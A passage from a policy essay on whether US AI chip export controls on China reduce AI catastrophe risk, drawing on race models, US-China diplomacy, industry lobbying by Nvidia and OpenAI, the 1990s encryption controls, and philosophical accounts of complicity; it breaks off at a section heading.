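Armstrong and colleagues' model has one winner and one moment of decision, and a wider gap between leader and follower always lowers the risk. This no longer holds if the follower can gamble on a technology it doesn't yet understand. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies countries that can either deploy a risky technology early or wait until they know how to make it safer. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower is not very capable, the follower holds back unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the follower is fairly close behind, it cuts corners to gamble for an advantage. In that case, the risk to both countries would fall if the follower caught up.

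A simplified version of the follower's choice shows why. Suppose the follower can deploy a half-tested system now, with a 30% chance of winning, a 10% chance of disaster and a 60% chance that the leader wins. If it waits, the leader is certain to win. Using the same payoffs as before, the follower does better by gambling whenever its enmity is above 0.25, which is the chance of disaster divided by the combined chance of disaster and winning (10 / 40). If the two countries were level, and waiting gave each an even chance of winning safely, neither would take that gamble at any level of enmity.

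Controls can make the gamble less attractive by lowering the follower's chance of winning. At a 10% chance, the follower gambles only if its enmity is above 0.5, and at 2% the threshold is 0.83. A follower with an enmity of 0.4 would stop gambling if the controls cut its chance from 30% to 10%. But if the controls also raised its enmity to 0.6, it would still gamble.

Controls that both widen the gap and raise hostility make this kind of race safer only if they leave the follower too weak to try to win. China's best models are only months behind, so it isn't that weak. By this reasoning, leaky controls may be the worst kind, because they anger Beijing without putting a win out of its reach.

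There is a little experimental evidence on how people behave when they fall behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. Unsafe choices raised a player's own risk of a setback at the end, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers found no difference between the two higher-risk groups, which they had planned to compare. Players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either.

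In an unplanned analysis of 338 participants, a player's odds of making an unsafe choice nearly doubled when an opponent had just made one. Players who were behind also chose unsafe development more often than players who were ahead, though the statistical evidence for this was borderline. The players were not governments, and the risk in the experiment fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI catastrophe would hit both sides. Still, if the stronger of the two effects carries over to the real race, Chinese developers' caution may depend more on whether they see American companies cutting corners than on how far ahead those companies are.

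### Pausing while a rival catches up

Two models from 2026 allow the players to stop for a while, which makes them more relevant to the case for using a lead to slow down. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. In the model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Both states race when they are nearly level and don't fear a catastrophe enough. With a wider gap, it may be rational for the leader to pause while the follower keeps racing. Both pause if they think losing control of the AI would be bad enough.

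So a wider gap could give Washington a reason to pause but would not necessarily give Beijing one. Hostility makes a pause harder in this model because it raises the value of winning. If controls increased both the gap and the hostility, an American pause could become more or less likely. A Chinese pause would probably depend on how much Chinese leaders feared losing control of AI, and the controls do nothing to increase that fear.

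Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms, though they think their results might also apply to the United States and China. In their model, safety research advances at a steady pace. Once the most capable AI goes beyond what that research can handle, there is a continuing risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Both firms race if the risk is low, but if it is high enough, they can restrain themselves without any agreement. The follower then races, while the leader goes a chosen distance beyond the safe level and pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. The model gives both firms the same top speed. If export controls slowed the follower, the leader could presumably pause for longer, which is essentially Amodei's argument for the controls.

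Secrecy makes this kind of restraint harder, because a firm that can hide its progress for a time can build a large lead before its rival can respond. This seems to conflict with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that knowledge increases the danger, but in their model teams choose only once, while in Fudenberg and Koh's model firms keep watching and reacting to each other. The second assumption is more realistic for a competition that lasts years. The harm from secrecy is also a point against the controls, which encourage Chinese developers to use smuggled and domestic chips that outsiders can't easily count.

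### Is China racing at all?

These models assume that both sides badly want to win the race, and several researchers doubt that China does. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that most of Beijing's influential policy advisers did not expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks, any time soon. They found no sign of a vast state project to build it, and Chinese policy concentrated on getting businesses to use AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, from May 2026, adds that the government has not pooled the country's compute, which a serious state effort would require, and that its latest five-year plan promises only to explore ways of developing general AI.

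*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The paper agrees that Beijing does not appear to be racing, at least in public, but warns that China may feel it has to race if Americans keep insisting there is one.

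Some Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and Roussel and colleagues mention an Alibaba plan for superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion in investment. Private companies can cut corners on safety without instruction from Beijing. But they have much less money than their American competitors, and the state could restrain them.

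If the Chinese government is not yet racing, the rough figures above could understate the harm from the controls, because its enmity would start low and have plenty of room to rise. American officials who describe chip controls as a way to win the race could then help push it into racing.

However, the controls may be one reason why China isn't racing. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that it would make little sense for Chinese laboratories to bet everything on building AGI with ever more compute, because they have fewer advanced chips and less money. *Safety Not Guaranteed* similarly finds that a weak follower tends to hold back. If Ng is right, selling China many more chips could encourage the race that opponents of the controls want to avoid. Nobody knows what Beijing would do with abundant American chips, so the argument that it has little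 interest in AGI might not hold without the controls.

### Could the controls spoil a later agreement?

The argument that the controls harm future negotiations depends on whether the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think superintelligence presents a trust dilemma, in which each country would prefer that both hold back and races only if it expects the other to. They reason that an AI powerful enough to defeat a superpower's army would also threaten the country that built it if it got out of control, and that trying to build one could provoke a rival to attack the data centres first. Two well-informed governments should therefore be willing to stop, provided each can check that the other has stopped too.

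Signals matter a great deal in a trust dilemma. Katzke and Futerman say that a country can try to keep a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence, so chip controls are not necessarily a sign of racing. But AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*, which presents the same case for a wider audience, counts American export controls on chips and models among the signs that the United States is moving towards that race. If Beijing sees the controls the same way, it has less reason to expect American restraint and so less reason to hold back. Rendall and colleagues seem to see the controls this way too, since they cite the loosening of the chip rules as evidence that Washington has not been racing consistently.

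Others think that if the controls succeed in holding China back, an equal agreement will be harder to reach. Chinese leaders remember the century in which stronger powers exploited a technologically backward China, and they are unlikely to accept permanent inferiority in AI, so a lasting deal would have to set the same limit for both sides. The further ahead America is, the more it would give up under such a limit, and the harder it would be to persuade Congress to accept it. The Cold War offers some support for this view, because the superpowers signed their first treaty limiting nuclear missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. But they had agreed to ban most nuclear tests in 1963, when America had several times as many warheads, so not every useful agreement requires equality.

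*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. In the model, when being first brings large rewards, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large. Export controls could move the United States and China into that range or out of it, depending on how large the gap was to begin with.

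Defenders of the controls reply that the diplomatic damage is already done. The United States has restricted chip sales since October 2022, and they argue that China has long since drawn its conclusions about US intentions, so lifting the restrictions now would give up the advantage without restoring trust. They also argue that countries routinely refuse to sell rivals fighter jets or satellite parts, and nobody treats that as a declaration of hostility.

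Critics answer that chips are more like oil than fighter jets, because most of their uses are civilian, and that cutting off a country's oil is plainly a hostile act. They add that reversing a hostile measure restores some of the lost trust, even if not all of it. That seems right about diplomacy in general. And the claim that the damage to relations is already done applies only to the existing rules. The three bills now before Congress would add new restrictions and give Beijing new grounds for complaint.

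The other reply is that the controls give America leverage to negotiate limits on AI. China is more likely to accept limits if the alternative is a race it expects to lose. If America supplied the chips first, China would be better able to race and would have less to gain from a deal. This is sound bargaining advice, but it applies only if America intends to make a deal. Critics say that neither the Biden nor the Trump administration restricted chips in order to win a pause, and that America already has plenty of leverage over China, which trusts it very little.

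The leverage may also be shrinking. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are not a permanent chokepoint, citing smuggling and more efficient methods. It also criticises American policy for changing so often that even allies can't plan around it. The same unpredictability would weaken any promise to China, since Beijing could make concessions to get the controls lifted and then see the next president restore them.

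### What happened while the controls were in force

The controls did not stop talks on AI risk with China. The first ones took place after the controls began in October 2022. China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in November 2023, about two weeks after the United States tightened the chip rules. American and Chinese officials held their governments' first dedicated meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

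None of these steps limited the development of AI. The Geneva meeting ended without an agreement, and Chinese officials used part of it to complain about American restrictions on their AI industry. So the controls did use up some of the meeting's time and goodwill. It is hard to say whether the meeting would have achieved more without them. The two governments sent delegations with different concerns, and neither was then proposing to restrict its own developers.

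In July 2024 Beijing suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States, citing American arms sales to Taiwan rather than export controls. Disputes over Taiwan, tariffs and the South China Sea would probably have damaged relations even without the chip controls. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke report that American experts think export controls have made cooperation on AI governance harder. But they also name other obstacles, including the decision to leave Chinese institutions out of the international network of AI safety institutes. Washington had also put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist.

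American rhetoric may do as much damage as the chip rules. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant said that the plan's opening line about a race for global dominance made life very hard for people in China arguing for safeguards. The government could have left that line out without loosening any chip restrictions.

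China's clearest retaliation against the controls was economic. In December 2024, one day after Washington extended them to high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and weapons. The ban does not show that Chinese developers cut safety work or that officials refused to discuss AI risks.

China's July 2026 protest against the three chip bills was also about trade. Chow quotes Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, telling the United States to stop "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" economic and technological issues, and to stop hobbling Chinese companies. In the quoted remarks, Liu does not threaten to end cooperation on AI safety.

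Relations were in some ways improving at the time. In May, Transformer noted a *Wall Street Journal* report that the two governments were considering official AI talks, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side. Xi made a state visit to Washington in September, even though the chip controls were in force and the Senate's defence bill was due to include the three new measures. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that Democrats used the visit to demand tighter rules, and that Senator Chuck Schumer accused Trump of having "negotiated away" the existing ones.

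Opponents of the controls could point out that the thaw followed the loosening of the H200 rules. The loosening may have helped, but it came alongside wider efforts to calm the trade dispute, so it is hard to attribute much of the thaw to it. The loosening also didn't persuade Beijing to rely on American chips again, as the stockpile of H200s in Hong Kong shows.

In early September, before the visit, technology industry groups told congressional leaders in a letter that the bill requiring chips to report their location would undermine American diplomacy by making American products look untrustworthy. They were mainly concerned about foreign customers, which is a separate issue from whether Beijing would agree to limits on dangerous AI.

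On 16 October, about three weeks after Xi's visit, China's commerce ministry proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, AI agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne, the draft would exempt technology that is already public, and the ministry said one of its aims was to prevent misuse. The American controls probably influenced the proposal, both as a provocation and as an example to copy. But China now has valuable AI technology of its own and would have reasons to protect it anyway. The draft could make the rivalry worse by reducing contact between the two countries' developers. It could also make a bargain easier, because each government would have restrictions it could offer to lift.

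### Terms for lifting the controls

On this record, the controls have caused economic retaliation and regular complaints, but they have not prevented contact over AI. The greater worry is their effect on negotiations that have barely started. An agreement to limit the most powerful AI would require far more of both countries than the statements they have made so far. They met in Geneva despite their distrust, but the same level of distrust could easily lead them to keep inspectors out of their data centres.

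Defenders of the controls could answer much of this worry by saying what China would have to do to get the controls lifted. Washington might, for instance, license H200s for data centres that admit inspectors, and withdraw the licences if a developer broke agreed limits. That would preserve American leverage and give Chinese officials who favour safeguards a benefit to point to. As long as Washington asks for money in exchange for chips, as it did with the H200, Beijing has little reason to think that accepting limits on dangerous AI would get it more of them.

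## Can someone oppose the controls and still favour AI safety?

Yes, someone can oppose the controls for the sake of AI safety, for example because they think the controls spoil the chances of an agreement with China. They may be wrong about the controls and still want AI to be safe. Critics' claim that opposing the controls "amounts to" opposing AI safety is less clear, because it could be about what opponents want, what their opposition causes, or what it reveals about them.

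### What "amounts to" could mean

As a claim about intention, "opposing AI safety" means wanting AI to be less safe, or wanting to defeat the controls because they make it safer. Hardly anyone who opposes the controls fits that description. Even a chipmaker that fought the controls to protect its sales, while privately believing that they reduce the risk of catastrophe, would be accepting the risk rather than seeking it. That would be bad enough, but the chipmaker would be indifferent to safety rather than hostile to it.

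Opposing the controls amounts to opposing AI safety in effect, whatever the opponent's motives, if the controls on balance reduce the chance of a catastrophe and the opposition weakens or delays them. A columnist who attacks a good rule but has no influence on legislators does not make AI less safe. If the controls turned out to increase the risk, their supporters would be the ones opposing safety in effect, however worried about AI they were.

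"Amounts to" also suggests that the two things are about equal in size, so the person's other actions matter. In the earlier invented example, the controls lengthen the American lead from 6 months to 12, and developers spend a quarter of it, 3 months, on safety. A law requiring developers to spend half of a 6-month lead on safety would also give them 3 months. Someone who defeated the controls but got that law passed would leave developers with as much time for safety as someone who got the controls adopted and did nothing else.

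Finally, the claim could be that opposition is evidence of indifference. For that to be right, people who don't care about an AI catastrophe must be more likely to oppose the controls than people who do. Even if they are, a particular opponent may still care about preventing a catastrophe.

### When opposition is evidence of indifference

People who want AI to be safe will support the controls only if they also think that the controls work, that the side effects don't cancel the benefit, and that any harm to other things they care about is acceptable. Someone who opposes the controls may reject one or more of these claims or may not care about AI safety, and the opposition alone doesn't show which. Similarly, a doctor who wants to prevent cancer deaths may oppose a screening programme because its false alarms lead to needless operations.

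OpenAI offers a small example of a company citing safety as a reason to relax export controls. In October 2025, it asked the White House to loosen some chip-era export rules for AI safety testing, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia*. The company may also have had other motives.

Opposing the controls can still be evidence that someone doesn't care about AI safety, but it is weak evidence when that person is a chip executive. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of 200 chip executives care about an AI catastrophe and 100 don't, and that the controls cost all of them money. Of those who don't care, 95 oppose the controls. Of those who do, 60 oppose them anyway, because they doubt that the controls work or have talked themselves into doubting it. Then 95 of the 155 opponents, or 61%, don't care about a catastrophe, compared with 50%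 of all the executives.

Now suppose that 80% of the opponents who care back some other measure against catastrophe, while only 20% of the indifferent ones do. Among the opponents who back no other measure, 12 care and 76 don't, so 86% are indifferent. On these numbers, backing no alternative is far stronger evidence of indifference than opposing the controls.

Rejecting many safety measures is weaker evidence of indifference to safety than it may seem, because a single belief can explain all the rejections. Someone who is sure that AI can't cause a catastrophe, or that governments always regulate technology badly, will reject each proposal, and may be badly mistaken but still care about safety.

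### Who opposes the controls, and why

Some critics argue from a concern for AI safety. Zilan Qian's essay *Why We Shouldn't Call Export Controls "AI Safety"* argues that Americans damage the cause of AI safety in China and elsewhere by equating export controls with AI safety. It describes American researchers who assume that a Chinese person will want to help them study export controls. In a reply, Silicon Ranch argues that different institutions can handle containment and dialogue, with RAND, an American think tank, working on controls while Concordia AI talks to Chinese developers. It adds that these developers can also adopt safety measures without Western help. Qian's complaint is partly about the label, so someone could accept it and still support the controls as security policy.

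On the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can, a user called alesziegler asked whether loosening the controls was good or bad for humanity. The user had read many arguments that it was very bad, from people whose judgement they respected, but thought the arguments made no sense. The post is one person's tentative view, but a safety advocate would ask the same question.

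Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, argue that the United States cannot use export controls to stop frontier AI from spreading. They also criticise Washington's assumptions about domestic regulation, so their doubts about the controls are not a general case for leaving AI alone.

Other opponents disagree with supporters about how close the danger is. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* cites Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, who traces the 2022 controls to a judgement inside the National Security Council that AI would advance as fast as the best chips allowed. Someone who expects that progress to stop well short of superintelligence has less reason to keep the controls.

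Economic critics mostly argue that the controls defeat their own purpose. Sun (2026), in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, thinks that tighter controls strengthen China's incentives to acquire AI capabilities by deepening the shortage that drives the effort. ICLE's *You Can’t Export Control the Future* calls the concern behind Anthropic's support for controls understandable but argues for "defensive AI" instead. Someone can accept the economic criticism and still oppose selling more chips. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* says that the Biden-era controls "turbocharged" China's drive for self-reliance but doubts that renewed sales would keep China dependent on American technology.

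The chip industry's objections are more practical. SIA (2025), the trade association for American chipmakers, asked Congress to drop the GAIN AI Act, saying it would hold up legitimate sales indefinitely and that those sales fund research and factories in the United States. ITI (2025), the Information Technology Industry Council, which represents a wider range of technology companies, called the act overly broad and warned that it would strain the Bureau of Industry and Security. Someone who strongly supports controls could share that last worry, since the bureau's small staff would have less time to catch smugglers.

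Some people reject one measure and accept others. The White House opposes the three chip bills, according to Semafor, but its own rules ban Blackwell sales to China. Semafor's *Uncommon Bonds* (2025) reports that European officials objected to Biden's January 2025 framework because it limited how many chips NATO members such as Poland and Estonia could buy. Someone could share that objection and still want no chips to reach China.

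Huang put himself in this group in December 2025, when he told reporters, "I've said repeatedly that we support export control" (Brown, 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang meets behind closed doors with Trump, then Republican senators*). He added that American companies should have "the best and the most and first". The GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority, had a similar stated purpose, yet he called it "even more detrimental" than Biden's framework, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits*.

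The two positions can be compatible. If American buyers already get the chips they want, a legally required queue only adds delay. But Huang also said that Nvidia should offer China "the most competitive chips we can", so it is unclear what controls on sales to China he would support. In his December 2026 testimony, he said that the government sets policy and that Nvidia's responsibility is to comply fully, which is a commitment to obey the rules but not an expression of support for them.

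The reasons differ in how much they suggest about concern for safety:

| Opponents | Main reason | What the opposition suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-minded critics | Controls won't contain AI, or they hinder cooperation | Concern for safety, possibly mistaken |
| Those who expect no superintelligence soon | The danger is too remote to justify the cost | A lower estimate of the risk |
| Economic critics | Controls speed up China's own industry | Little, since most of them are arguing about American advantage |
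| Chipmakers and their associations | Lost sales and slow licensing | Little, since they would object either way |
| Opponents of one bill | Faults in that bill | Nothing, if they back another control that does the same job |

### Huang on other safety measures

A chip executive's opposition to chip controls is weak evidence that he opposes AI safety, so Huang's views on other safety measures matter more. In the week he attacked the GAIN AI Act, he warned that separate AI laws in each state would bring the industry to a halt. Someone could object to that and still want one strong federal law. But in September 2026 he told a conference, "We don't need any new laws. We don't need new regulations," as reported by Stanciuc (2026) in *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*. Amodei had argued for a slowdown on the same stage earlier that day.

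A few days later Huang told CBS that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending by 2030. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reports that in the same interview he called concerns about AI safety legitimate and said companies should put engineering effort into safety and verification. He wanted companies held to existing law and suspected that those who warn of doom hope to escape it. So he does not dismiss safety, but treats it as a matter of ordinary engineering and liability. That approach may work for faulty products, but it is little use against a catastrophe, because no one would be left to sue.

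Huang has also supported stopping AI developers under some conditions. In August he said that laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). In September he went further and said that if laboratories insist they can't control their products, "we have to shut the labs down" (Ruberry, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as 'distraction'*). Taken literally, that is more drastic than anything in the three chip bills.

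It is hard to know how seriously to take the remark, which sounds more like a challenge to the laboratories to stop complaining than a policy. It depends on a company declaring its own product uncontrollable. The government also has no general power to stop a training run, so a dependable way of shutting laboratories down would probably require a new law, and Huang says nobody needs new laws.

Together, these statements are fair evidence that Huang gives little weight to catastrophic risk. They are much better evidence than his lobbying on chips, which his company's revenue would explain by itself. But they don't establish that he is indifferent to catastrophe, because someone who sincerely believed the chance was zero would say much the same. A later section asks whether his reasons are sincere.

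### Is silence opposition?

The leading AI developers have split over the chip bills. In early September 2026, the trade association ITI wrote to the armed services committees of both chambers asking them to strip all three from the defence bill, arguing that they would hurt American dominance in world markets. Anthropic, which supports the bills, left ITI over the letter, according to *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* (Curi, 2026).

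Anthropic deserves the same scrutiny as Nvidia. It sells AI models, not chips, so the controls hold back its Chinese competitors while costing it few sales. Its support for the controls is about as predictable from its interests as Nvidia's opposition, and is no better as evidence of what it cares about. Its support for rules that would bind Anthropic itself is better evidence. Curi notes that Anthropic has also split from OpenAI and Google over AI safety legislation.

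OpenAI has moved the other way. In March 2025 it told the administration that it supported "strict export controls" on China. By June 2026 its proposed federal framework had only one line about strengthening export controls and didn't mention China. In October, Stan, citing Politico, reported that the company had stopped pushing for limits on chip sales. A congressional aide said, "Silence is doing Nvidia's work for it." A lobbyist attributed the silence to a reluctance to challenge President Trump. OpenAI also has reasons not to annoy Nvidia, which invested $30 billion in it in February and agreed in August to guarantee up to $105 billion for a data centre that OpenAI will lease.

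Staying silent to avoid a quarrel with the president is different from wanting the bills to fail. The silence could still be opposition in effect if OpenAI's support would have changed votes, and the bills' sponsors had been counting on that support. But according to Faisal's report, congressional leaders had agreed by early December to include the measures anyway, so the silence seems to have done little damage so far. It also isn't strong evidence that OpenAI is indifferent to safety, since the company paused training of its most capable models in September, which was probably a much bigger sacrifice than a letter to Congress would have been.

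However, Curi lists OpenAI, Google and Nvidia as members of ITI, a trade association. When Anthropic left, ITI said its membership was "aligned" in thinking the bills undermine American technology. A trade association can't represent every member's view on every bill, but a member that disagrees can say so. If OpenAI lets ITI speak for it, legislators can reasonably count it as an opponent of the bills, but not as an opponent of AI safety.

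ITI's position is awkward for Nvidia too. Huang told the Senate that stopping smugglers requires industry and government to work together, while ITI, Nvidia's trade association, was asking Congress to drop the Chip Security Act, the bill that deals with smuggling most directly. There may be good objections to the bill's tracking requirements, but a company that says it wants smuggling stopped should be able to name a version it would accept.

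### Supporting the controls and opposing safety rules

People can also support chip controls and oppose AI safety rules at home, as the Trump administration did in its 2025 Action Plan. Transformer describes how the technology industry has used the idea of a race with China to argue for export controls, military partnerships and less regulation. It quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who wrote in an essay against AI safety regulation that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance".

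Someone can consistently oppose the controls and favour AI safety if their aim is to stay ahead of China. Semafor reported that three conservative groups, including Heritage Action and American Compass, also argued for staying ahead of China in a letter urging House leaders to pass the chip bills. They called dominance in advanced chips a national and economic security imperative.

Someone's position on the controls is therefore a poor guide to whether they care about AI safety. A longer lead doesn't help if developers don't use it for safety work, so a supporter who does nothing to encourage that work could do less for safety than an opponent who gets developers to use the lead they already have. The supporter might still reduce the risk of the Chinese state misusing AI, but not the risk of an American developer losing control of its own model.

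### The encryption controls of the 1990s

The United States has had a similar argument before, over encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s the government treated strong encryption as a munition, and companies could easily export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number an attacker has to try. Officials wanted American intelligence agencies to keep reading foreign communications.

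Netscape, which made the leading web browser, offered Americans a version with 128-bit keys and foreigners one with 40-bit keys. In August 1995 the French computer scientist Damien Doligez broke a 40-bit key in eight days, using about 120 workstations. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke another in three and a half hours.

Cryptographers, civil liberties groups and software companies all opposed the US export controls on encryption. They argued that weak encryption exposed ordinary users, including Americans who exchanged data with people abroad, to criminals and foreign spies. The companies also wanted the export sales. In 1996 an expert committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, recommended relaxing the controls step by step without abolishing them. The government lifted most restrictions on retail products in January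 2000.

The opponents were largely right about security. In 2015 researchers discovered two flaws, FREAK and Logjam, that let attackers make modern browsers and servers use the old export-strength keys, which much software still supported. The export rules were meant to protect the United States, but they were still making Americans less secure 15 years after the government had relaxed them.

This history shows that people can oppose a security measure without opposing security. The software companies stood to gain and were still right about weak keys, so a commercial motive doesn't make an argument wrong. The two sides also meant different things by security, since officials were concerned with what intelligence agencies could read and opponents with whether ordinary people's data was safe. Senators and safety advocates talk past each other about chips in much the same way.

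The comparison with chips fails in important respects. Encryption protects the person who uses it, so a rule that weakens it does direct harm. Withholding an H200 from a Chinese developer doesn't directly make anyone's AI less safe. The harm critics fear depends on how Beijing reacts, for instance by building its own chips sooner or refusing to negotiate. Opponents of the encryption rules also wanted strong encryption for everyone, which would itself improve security. Selling more chips to China would not itself make AI safer, so an opponent who cares about safety needs some other proposal.

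Encryption was also much harder to contain. Foreign companies were already selling strong products in the 1990s, and anyone could copy the software almost for free. AI chips are physical goods that only a few companies can make well. The parallel works better for controls on AI models, which are software. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* argues that the 1990s disputes settled that the government can control the export of code. The June 2026 order against Anthropic was new because it covered a service that customers can use at any time, under rules written for separate transfers of identifiable items.

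The encryption dispute was also easier to settle with evidence. Doligez and Goldberg could break a key and publish how long it took. Nobody can run a comparable test of whether selling H200s to China makes an AI catastrophe more likely, so reasonable people can disagree about the chip controls for much longer.

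## When does a supplier's lobbying make it complicit in a risk?

Complicity is a blameworthy contribution to a wrong that someone else commits. A supplier can become complicit through lobbying if it knowingly helps remove a safeguard and someone else then does wrong because the safeguard is gone. Philosophers disagree about whether the supplier's own efforts have to make a difference. Some also think a company can wrong people simply by exposing them to a risk, even if no one else does wrong.

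If the chip controls do reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe, then on nearly all of these views Nvidia bears some blame for the approval of H200 sales to China, which it probably helped bring about. The views differ more on the GAIN AI Act, which Congress might have dropped even without Nvidia's lobbying.

### Three accounts of complicity

In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that people are accountable for what a group does if they intend to do their part in it, however little their part matters. One of his main examples is the Allied bombing of Dresden in February 1945. Thousands of airmen took part, and the city would have burned just as badly without any one of them. If each man were responsible only for the difference he made, nobody would be responsible for the firestorm. Kutz holds each airman accountable for the whole raid because each meant to take part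 in it.

Gardner's *Complicity and causality* rejects the idea that someone can take part in a wrong without making a difference to it. A principal, the person who commits the wrong, makes a difference directly, while an accomplice makes a difference to what the principal does. Someone who lends a burglar a ladder is an accomplice if the burglar uses it. If the burglar doesn't use the ladder and the loan didn't encourage him, the lender may have a bad character but is not complicit in the burglary.

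The difference an accomplice makes does not have to be decisive. Gardner (2008), in *Moore on Complicity and Causality*, says that accomplices contribute to their principals' acts in varying ways. Criminal lawyers also distinguish influence from decisive influence. According to *The Contribution of Complicity*, help or encouragement must contribute significantly to a crime, even if the crime would have happened anyway, while procuring a crime requires that it would not have happened otherwise. Michael Moore, the legal philosopher Gardner was answering, thinks that many accomplices cause nothing. He counts as accomplices some people who only raise the chance of a crime, which is useful for thinking about risk.

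Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, put more weight on what the accomplice knew. One of their main cases is the refugee camps in Zaire after the 1994 genocide in Rwanda. Men who had taken part in the genocide controlled many of the camps and lived off the aid. Lepora and Goodin argue that an aid agency was complicit if it knew where its supplies were going and contributed anyway, even though it did not share these men's aims or join in their plans. They add that complicity can be the right choice overall if it is the only way to achieve a greater good, such as keeping refugees alive.

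In their account, blame depends on how bad the principal's wrong is, how responsible the accomplice is for contributing, how much the contribution made or might have made possible, and how far the accomplice shares the wrongdoer's purpose. *What is complicity?*, a summary of the book on Joseph Reagle's website, puts this as a formula:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

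Responsibility multiplies both halves of the formula, so someone who could not have known about the wrong bears no blame, however terrible it was. An eager supporter who contributes nothing still bears some blame through the second half, which measures shared purpose. A supplier that cares only about the sale has no shared purpose, so its blame depends entirely on the first half. Oddly, the second half as written doesn't grow with the badness of the wrong, so cheering on a burglary would be as blameworthy as cheering on a massacre unless a worse purpose gets a higher score.

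### Causing, contributing and being linked

Companies often use a more practical standard, the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The principles are not legally binding. They distinguish between companies that cause a harm, companies that contribute to it, and companies that are only linked to it through their products or business partners.

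According to the UN human rights office's 2012 guide to the principles, a company contributes to harm if, for example, it gives a government data about internet users that the government uses to prosecute dissidents. A clothing company is linked to harm if its supplier breaks its contract by passing embroidery work to child labourers. A company that contributes to harm should stop and help to repair the damage, while one that is only linked to it should use its influence over the business partner.

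Huang's defence over smuggling is, in effect, that Nvidia is at most linked to it. When Senator Andy Kim asked about companies that rent out computing power, Huang said "obviously they're not my customers", as Mollman and Feldman report. Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, whose machines then pass through other hands. That defence doesn't cover lobbying, which Nvidia does itself. The commentary on the Guiding Principles names lobbying as an activity that companies should keep consistent with their human rights commitments. The principles also cover possible future harms, so a company cannot wait for a catastrophe before considering what its lobbying might lead to.

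### Who is the wrongdoer?

Lepora and Goodin deal with cases where someone has clearly done wrong, as in Rwanda. With AI, it is much less clear who the wrongdoer would be. An obvious candidate is a Chinese developer that buys H200s and trains a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. That developer would be reckless even if nothing went wrong, just as a drunk driver is reckless even if he gets home safely. But a Chinese developer that took as much care as its competitors would be harder to call a wrongdoer, even though its models might still add to the danger.

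If selling chips to China shortens the American lead, as supporters of controls argue, an American developer could rush out the model that causes the catastrophe. That developer would be the principal wrongdoer because it chose to cut corners. The Chinese buyer would only have competed, and Nvidia would only have added to the pressure on the developer.

Perhaps no single developer does anything seriously wrong. Each might add a risk small enough to look acceptable, as each driver adds a little to a city's smog, while the total risk is unacceptable. The concept of complicity fits this situation badly because there is no particular wrong for a supplier to contribute to.

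For lobbying, the most plausible principal wrongdoers are the officials who loosen the controls. They make an identifiable decision at a known time, and a lobbyist can plainly influence it. If the controls reduce the risk of catastrophe and officials give them up for revenue or as a favour, they wrong the people they endanger, whatever the developers do later. A company that urged them to do it could be complicit in that wrong. But if the officials made an honest mistake about the risk, they may not have done wrong either, in which case there is again no wrong for the company to be complicit in.

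### Imposing a risk without a principal

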